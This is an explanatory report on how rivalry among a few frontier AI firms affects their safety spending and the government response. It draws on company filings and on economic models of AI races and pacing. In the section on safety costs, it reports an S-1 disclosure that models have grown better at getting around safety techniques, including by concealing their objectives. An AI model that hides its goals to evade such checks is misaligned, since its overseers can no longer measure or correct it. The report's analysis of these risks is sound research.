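# How competition among a few leading AI firms shapes safety investment and government response

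## The firms, the cost of safety and the claims to be tested

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Training means running a very large program over text, code and images, on thousands of specialised chips, until it can write, reason and carry out tasks on a computer. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (whose Google DeepMind unit makes Gemini), Meta (which owns Facebook) and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that leaders of all five, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek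 and Alibaba also train large models, many of them open-weight, which means anyone may download and run them.

People inside and outside these companies commonly worry that each skimps on safety for fear of losing the lead, and that governments do not intervene. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, critics told Mills (2026) that trillions of dollars in incentives to push ahead will always outweigh the case for slowing down. Others answered that a company whose product does harm may face civil or criminal liability, and that people can work out how to build the technology safely. Testing these opinions about incentives requires breaking them into smaller claims, which takes some background on the market.

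### Why there are so few firms

Costs largely explain why only a few firms lead. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out that a developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, while each further use of the model costs little. If training costs F and each use costs c, the average cost over q uses is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less and still cover its training costs, while two developers serving the same market must each pay F. Economists call an industry with this cost structure a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards one or a few producers, with lively competition among less capable models. They added that newcomers also face a shortage of computing power, data and skilled people, as well as a first-mover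 advantage, which is the extra profit or power that goes to the firm that arrives or deploys first.

There are still few firms, but their order has changed. OpenAI was the clear market leader in mid-2023. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Being first did not secure OpenAI's lead. This matters for any argument about racing, because a leader that a rival can overtake within three years probably can't take its time the way an uncatchable leader could.

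Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Most of the money in this industry goes on chips and the data centres that house them. A tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion, with Microsoft third at $70.9 billion. AIStockWire is an investor newsletter, and its tally is rough. It counts contracts at face value, including optional upper limits, and largely leaves out companies that build their own data centres, such as Google.

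Some AI firms also supply or invest in their rivals. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and in 2023 Vipra and Korinek already listed Google's parent company among Anthropic's investors and Microsoft among OpenAI's. Google competes with Anthropic for customers but also earns money from Anthropic's growth.

### What the firms earn and owe

Anthropic's accounts have been public since 26 October 2026, when the company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before a first public sale of shares. It published third-quarter figures a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report the main numbers. OpenAI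 has made no such filing, so its figures come from investor documents and from people who spoke to journalists. Stan (2026) reports OpenAI's spending plans in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
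| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
| Future spending, mostly on computing | $895.4 billion, signed | $856 billion, planned |
| Reported by | Nolan; Rijo | Dina; Stan |

The columns are not exactly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, so part of the revenue gap comes from accounting differences. "Adjusted" figures leave out costs such as pay in shares. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

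Anthropic's spending commitments matter more to the question of racing than its losses do. About $70 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so at the current rate a year's commitments would use up about a year's revenue before the company paid any staff. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of the contracts as non-cancelable, including deals under which Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. A developer with such contracts has to keep paying during a pause. Still, Anthropic could survive a delay of a few weeks. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, roughly twice what falls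 due in the coming year. The pressure to race comes from the growth Anthropic was counting on when it signed the contracts.

The accounts also show signs of hurry. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which it told investors costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. It also estimated the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut its own prices aggressively in the same period. This isn't direct evidence about safety, but it shows that Anthropic paid a premium to keep up with demand and that both companies gave up revenue to keep customers.

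### What safety costs a developer

Safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to making its systems less dangerous, and the delay it accepts to do so. Some of these take much more away from capability work, the effort to make models more powerful, than others do.

Before a model is released, staff and outside evaluators test whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users. This takes specialists and some computing power, but mainly it takes weeks, during which the finished model earns nothing. Alignment research is the attempt to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend and to check that it does. Of all safety work, it competes most directly with capability work, because the same researchers could do either and the experiments run on the same chips. Spending on it is also the hardest to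 measure, because a model that follows instructions better is easier to sell, and a company could count the work as either safety or capability.

Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. It needs mostly different staff, though strict controls slow researchers down. Safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests. They use chips on every conversation they check and sometimes turn away honest customers. Delay needs no extra staff, but in a race it may set a firm back more than any other safety measure. Pacing is the deliberate form of delay, which slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

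Safety may also be getting more expensive, in which case a developer that keeps its safety budget constant gets less safety for it each year. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result.

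Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the November amendment, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo reads this as a possible trigger for extra safety rules. Under a framework, a test result can oblige the developer to act, but the developer writes the framework and can change it.

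Rivalry would probably affect some kinds of safety investment more than others. Good security protects the developer's own lead, and some alignment work improves the product, but extra weeks of testing for unlikely catastrophes mostly benefit other people. So if rivalry reduces safety investment, the cuts should appear first in testing time and in research that doesn't improve a product, and they may not be visible in a firm's total safety budget.

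### Why rivals might spend too little

Suppose two cooks run stalls under one wooden market roof. Grease builds up in their flues, and a fire in either flue would destroy both stalls. Closing early to clean costs a cook $60 a week in lost sales. Each dirty flue adds a 0.4% weekly chance of a fire that would cost each cook $10,000, so it adds $40 a week to each cook's expected loss.

Cleaning her flue costs a cook $60 but reduces her own expected loss by only $40, so she leaves it dirty, and her neighbour, facing the same choice, does too. Each then bears an expected loss of $80 a week. If both had cleaned, each would have lost $60.

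The fire is a shared hazard, a possible catastrophe that would harm everyone, whichever stall caused it. The $40 that one cook's dirty flue costs the other is an externality, a cost of her choice that falls on someone else and that she ignores. Two dirty flues are an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only her own. A cook who started cleaning by herself would lose $100 instead of $80. If the cooks got there step by step, each cleaning less because the other did, that was a race to the bottom. A common rule requiring both to clean would leave each of them $20 better off.

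Either of two changes to the story reverses the result. If one person owns both stalls, she counts the whole $80 that a clean flue saves, so she cleans. Vipra and Korinek argued similarly that concentration in AI may lead producers to take more account of the dangers, though they also warned that it could increase the industry's influence over its regulators. If a fire instead costs each cook $20,000, a dirty flue costs its own user $80, and both cooks clean without being told to. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the original $10,000 version or the $20,000 version is closer to the truth. Developers bear much of the loss from ordinary faults themselves, since customers leave. Catastrophes look more like the $10,000 version, because the harm would probably exceed what any developer could pay. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity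 to cover a catastrophe.

AI firms may also care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally bound to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of its board. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that the company would pace its work only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to rivals unless its AI helped build better AI. This is one reader's interpretation of a document that lawyers write to warn investors. If it is right, Anthropic would gladly do more for safety if its rivals had to do the same.

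### The claims

The argument about competition and government response comes down to four claims:

1. Rivalry lowers safety investment below what the same developers would choose if they did not fear losing the lead.
2. Rivalry drives developers to seek more influence over politics and society.
3. Governments are passive: they have placed no binding and enforced rules on frontier developers despite recognised risks.
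4. Weak state capacity, corruption or regulatory capture explains that passivity.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. Customers might pay for safer models, in which case competition would raise safety investment. A developer with no rivals would still have profits to protect from regulators, so heavy lobbying alone does not show that competition causes it.

The term "passive" also needs care, because a government can be forceful towards a developer and still passive about safety. Under the September accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to Rugaber and colleagues, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open whether the steps would later become law. Yet in February the same administration had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,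 after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. How passive government is may also differ by place, since the European Union and some American states have passed AI laws of their own.

State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do and enforce its decision. Corruption is the use of public office for private gain. Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules or regulators toward an industry's interest and away from the public's. Economists and political scientists developed the idea of regulatory capture for older industries.

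Lack of capacity, corruption and capture can all result in the same missing rule, so telling them apart requires looking at how officials act and what they decide. If capacity is the problem, officials try to act but fail. Posts stay empty, agencies cannot get the information they need, and rules stall even where the industry has no objection. More staff and better access to information should then produce more rules. If corruption is the problem, officials who hold a stake or receive a benefit should decide differently from colleagues who do not. Capture need not involve such differences between officials, but it shows in the content of decisions, as when a bill loses the provisions that developers opposed and keeps those that burden newcomers, while objections from other groups change little.

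The three causes can also reinforce one another. If an industry persuades legislators to underfund an agency, capture has produced weak capacity, and only the order of events would reveal it. All three explanations may also be wrong, because officials may simply believe that speed is worth the risk. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and a president who believes that could leave developers alone without being bribed or lobbied. Evidence that officials held this view before the industry approached them, and gave the same reasons in private as in public, would count against capture.

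Researchers cannot rerun the AI industry with two developers instead of five and compare the results. Economic models can vary the number of competitors, but their results depend on their assumptions. Experiments can vary that number with real people, though usually for small stakes. Older industries provide evidence from real markets with different numbers of competitors, but their accidents seldom threaten everyone. Company accounts and case records cover the AI firms themselves, but they describe a single history, the companies choose much of what they publish, and direct studies of safety spending are scarce. Lobbying data, official documents and interviews help test the political claims, but they also have gaps. For example, a recorded payment does not prove that it changed a vote. These methods have different weaknesses, so a finding supported by several of them deserves more trust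 than a strong result from only one.

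## Economic models in which rivalry reduces safety

The two cooks in the market left their flues dirty because part of the damage would fall on someone else. Unlike the cooks, AI developers may also skimp on safety to get ahead of their rivals, since whoever does can take customers and profits from the rest. Economists have modeled both motives by specifying what each developer wants and what it may choose, then looking for an equilibrium. Such models can show when rivalry would reduce safety, and by how much.

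### A race that a careless team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI, and later modellers have often borrowed from it or argued with it. The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
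- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A successful winner receives 1, and after a disaster everyone receives 0. A team whose rival succeeds receives 1 − e.

Armstrong and colleagues use e, or "enmity", for how much a team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. They use μ for how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. That seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it always can if they range from 0 to 0.5.

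Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. A win instead of a loss to a successful rival raises its payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es. The cut therefore gains it (ε/μ) × es. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

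es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches the formula in the paper. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1.0, so there is no disaster. Five teams choose s = 1/(5 × 0.5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The number of teams matters so much because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team with more rivals wins less often. If five teams all begin with complete precautions, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. A win is worth 0.5 more than a loss, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. The extra danger lowers that payoff by only 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002, because the team wins only a fifth of the time. It therefore makes the cut, and so do the others. With two teams, the extra danger from the same cut lowers the payoff by 0.01 × 1/2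 = 0.005, which cancels the gain.

Competition pushes the five teams down to a safety level of s = 0.4, where each can expect a payoff of 0.24. All five would prefer full safety, where each could expect 0.60.

In the same formula, halving enmity to 0.25 raises the five teams' safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculated the effect of a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. If every team pledged half, and valued a donated dollar at 80 cents, the effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.28, raising the five teams' safety to 0.72. The pledge works only if the teams trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a company with that much money might be able to obstruct the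 courts.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every precaution slows a team down. This is true of extra weeks of testing before a release, but not of alignment work that also makes a product easier to sell. They also assumed a winner-take-all race in which only the winner's AI could cause a disaster, but real developers release dangerous systems while in second or third place.

### What the teams know about one another

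The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take large risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With five teams and e = 0.5, the formula becomes x/3, so even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only a third.

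When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to drop to s − Δ to overtake it, and its expected payoff from winning that way is also s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. Up to that point, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead, which is a concern in an industry where leads can be lost quickly, as when Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's within three years.

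In the model that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead, so two teams that discover they are almost level have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and varies how much a lead improves the chance of winning. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Learning a rival's capability can make the race safer if the two sides turn out to be far apart, or more dangerous if they turn out to be close. Progress in AI depends partly on luck and on which research ideas work, so the extreme case in Armstrong and colleagues' model probably overstates the danger of openness, and it would be rash to conclude from it that developers should hide their progress from one another.

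Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks, and even less likely when there are many teams. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, a small reduction in a risk that was already fairly low. When teams know no one's capability, including their own, or know everyone's, adding teams never reduces the risk.

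### A fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, a team has a capability but no budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of what they call "doom" but delays arrival.

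They then asked what happens when the same total money and chips are spread over more firms, which they call fragmentation. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Because the total is fixed, the harm comes entirely from the change in how firms use their resources.

They also found a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom means a loss of 200 for every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. Four firms are already racing, with a 40% chance of doom. A fifth firm would raise that to 42% by joining, and would have a one in five chance of being the winner.

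If the fifth firm stays out, it expects to lose 0.40 × 200 = 80. If it joins, it expects to lose 0.42 × 200 = 84 but gain 0.58 × 1/5 × 100 = 11.6, for a net loss of 72.4, so joining is the better choice. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, firms that will suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Yet even the firm that comes first expects 0.58 × 100 − 0.42 × 200 = −26 from building AGI, and all five would be better off if nobody raced.

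This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on development. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm might support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That fits Mowshowitz's interpretation of Anthropic's share-sale filing, that the company would slow down only if everyone did. But a firm that wanted rules to burden newcomers would make the same request, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive.

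*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the argument about shared losses by modeling a catastrophe that enters every developer's payoff in the same way and therefore doesn't affect when they deploy. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow anyone down. This result depends on the assumption that a developer faces the same danger whether it or a rival deploys first. If a developer's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, a larger danger does give it some reason to wait.

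Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has room to spend on both development and safety, while above it they make doom more likely. A limit on computing power, which many people have proposed as a safety measure, could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggested that governments might instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

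The result about fragmentation applies most directly when existing resources are split among more developers, as when a court breaks up a company or a new developer rents chips that a rival would have used. A new developer that finances its own data centres also increases total resources, so anyone applying the model has to account for both the extra developer and the larger total.

### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

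*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from the externality. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

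The catastrophe in this model is a disastrous AI failure or a loss of control over AI. The monthly risk rises with how capable AI systems are and how fast developers improve them, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay allows more time for this research but also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the harm from the longer exposure.

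In a model with three developers, a catastrophe at any one of them eliminates the expected profits of all three. If they avoid catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the total value at stake. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are tied.

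Gan's central measure is how much risk one more month of delay would have to remove before a developer would accept the delay. He sums the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard, in which a total of 0.12 corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a developer because it gets its money sooner. Arriving earlier also raises its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth another 2.5%. A month's delay therefore costs the developer 2.75%.

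A developer that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard that a joint slowdown would remove. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would remove at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%, or a cumulative hazard of about 0.083. For N developers, Gan's general formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With his inputs it comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, which he rounds to 8.3%.

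A common rule that sets one research share for everybody changes both parts of the calculation. All three slow down together, so the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard. Nobody gains on anybody else, so speed no longer wins the prize. The only remaining cost of a month's delay is the 0.25% for waiting. Gan also calculated what would happen if he removed the prize motive or the externality alone:

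| What drives developers to speed up | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, moving from a race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share of that drop attributed to the prize motive depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the externality. Removing the prize motive first lowers the chance to 12%, which attributes 63 of the 69 points, or 91%, to the prize. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, which leaves 27 points, or 39%, for the prize. The average of the two shares is 65%.

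Any claim that "the prize explains 91% of the risk" depends on which of the two forces is counted first, because they multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including better odds of winning the prize. Neither force alone produces anything close to a race at 50%.

### Which of Gan's results survive other assumptions

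The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calls his numbers a scenario. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the value of a head start so that this was their best choice. His model estimates how much a common rule would change if developers raced this hard and the race were this dangerous, but it isn't evidence that either is true.

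Gan reran the model with other inputs, and the gap between racing and a common rule survived:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk | 25% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |
| Prize is a quarter of the total value | 49% | 5.8% |
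| Two developers | 53% | 5.8% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In every row, racing is at least six times as dangerous as the common rule. The size of the gap is much less stable, shrinking from 69 percentage points to 21 when the full-speed risk is 25%. The prize's share of the gap also falls, to 69% if Gan removes the prize first and to 44% on average, so on average the externality accounts for more than half.

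If the full-speed risk is lower still, below about 12%, developers who ignore part of the hazard and want their money sooner would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and the risk should be higher with one. Readers who accept the surveys have little reason to rely on his split between the prize and the externality.

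The case for delay also depends on safety research producing results. If developers learned nothing from it, a month's delay would only add a month of exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research adds knowledge at a constant rate. If the work gets harder as models improve, as Anthropic's warning to investors about measuring alignment suggests it might, delay could improve safety less than Gan assumed.

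His common rule nearly halts capability research, holding it to 0.06% of computing power for almost six years. Development still continues because the supply of computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. The rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so it does not account for what the public would lose from waiting for better AI or from a catastrophe.

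Gan reached a similar conclusion to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the number of competitors, but he gave each new developer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool. In his model, two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote 95%, the most they can because the other 5% goes to safety. Here Gan assumed that the number of developers does not change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. When he instead let each new developer add its own hazard, research shares could fall as the field grew, but total risk still rose with each developer from one to five.

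### What would slow the developers down

One careful developer reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. In Gan's main scenario, when a single developer cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When one developer holds back, its rivals become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make a further lead more valuable. With N developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each developer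 keeps whether or not it wins. The threshold is 3 for three developers and 15 for five, so with more developers, a small act of restraint is more likely to make the others speed up.

In these models, a developer has little chance to reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. Gan's developers choose their research share only once, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita as games in which players decide once and for all. In the paper's own model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, and both may hold back without government intervention if the danger is high enough.

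Full publication would also end the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward and add to one shared hazard, which that developer would then weigh in full. Developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns knowing how far ahead rivals are rather than sharing their findings.

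Real publication falls well short of that ideal. Delays in publishing give the developer a head start, research kept private restores the incentive to race, and foreign rivals can read what domestic firms publish. The model counts only catastrophe from AI that escapes control, so it omits harm by people who misuse published methods. The result is mainly useful for showing why secrecy and speed go together.

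In Gan's model, requiring every developer to give a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 53.6%. The drop would be larger, but developers feel safer and raise the share they give to capability research from 50% to 75%. That leaves no computing power for customers, which is possible because revenue during takeoff doesn't affect developers' decisions in the model. Real developers depend on customers to help pay for their chips, so a safety requirement would probably take some computing power away from research, and the true benefit could be larger.

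Gan applied the same reasoning to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit development speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each developer gains as much as before from arriving early. Making the controls legally binding wouldn't change that. Audits could still reduce the risk by making safety work better, but racing developers would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement by speeding up. The result on speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits can't delay a release. An auditor with the power to hold back an unsafe system would affect speed as well as safety.

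## Economic models in which rivals hold back or compete on safety

Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two firms that can respond to each other's speed would hold back without a common rule, even if they care only about profit. Other economists have studied markets where accidents cost a seller money, so competition can increase safety.

### Two firms that watch each other

Each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters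 strike, so a hazard of 0.03 means roughly a 3% chance of disaster in a year.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds. When both advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compared two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Two pacing firms that are level advance to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. A pacing firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it draws level, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the leader's capability. The leader decides whether and when to stop and let the other firm catch up.

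Suppose the hazard λ is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. The firms discount future profits at 0.10 a year, their profits grow at 0.04 when both race, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm starts with a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, profits grow at 0.02 without danger, and each firm is worth

1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

If both race, profits grow at 0.04, but the chance of losing everything works like extra discounting:

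1/(0.10 − 0.04 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.01, racing is worth 14.3 to each firm, more than pacing. At 0.03, racing is worth 11.1, less than pacing. The two are worth the same at 0.02.

These figures compare the firms' payoffs when both pace or both race, but they also show whether pacing can be an equilibrium. A firm that abandons pacing and races forever gets at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 0.01, that is more than it gets from pacing, so it races. At 0.03, it loses by abandoning pacing, provided its rival races in response.

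Racing may still be an equilibrium too. A leader that moves with the threshold for a year avoids λ of hazard and gives up 1 − g of capability. When both firms slow down, each unit of lost capability costs a firm only α − β, because its rival has lost the same amount. A leader that slows down alone pays the full α. With a constant hazard, this produces three regions:

| Hazard | Equilibrium between the two firms |
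|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the example, the lower boundary is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, but the upper boundary depends on α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the upper boundary is 0.05, and a hazard of 0.03 allows either outcome. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the upper boundary falls to 0.025, so at a hazard of 0.03 a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

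In the middle region, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one case Fudenberg and Koh analyze, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. A leader that expects this will race, although both firms would do better by pacing.

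Firms also won't pause if their capabilities are too far ahead of safety. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.03, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 2.6 years while safety caught up. If catching up would take longer, the lost growth and the danger during the wait would outweigh the benefit, and both firms would keep racing.

Several of these assumptions favour restraint. A lead raises a firm's profits but never wins it a final prize, whereas in Gan's model such a prize is a large part of why firms hurry. Safety improves at a fixed rate, at no cost to the firms. Both firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is beyond it. Real developers disagree about both, and in the example a firm that believed the hazard was 0.01 would pull ahead of a rival that believed it was 0.03.

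### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag of L years between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival may race in response, but it never closes the gap.

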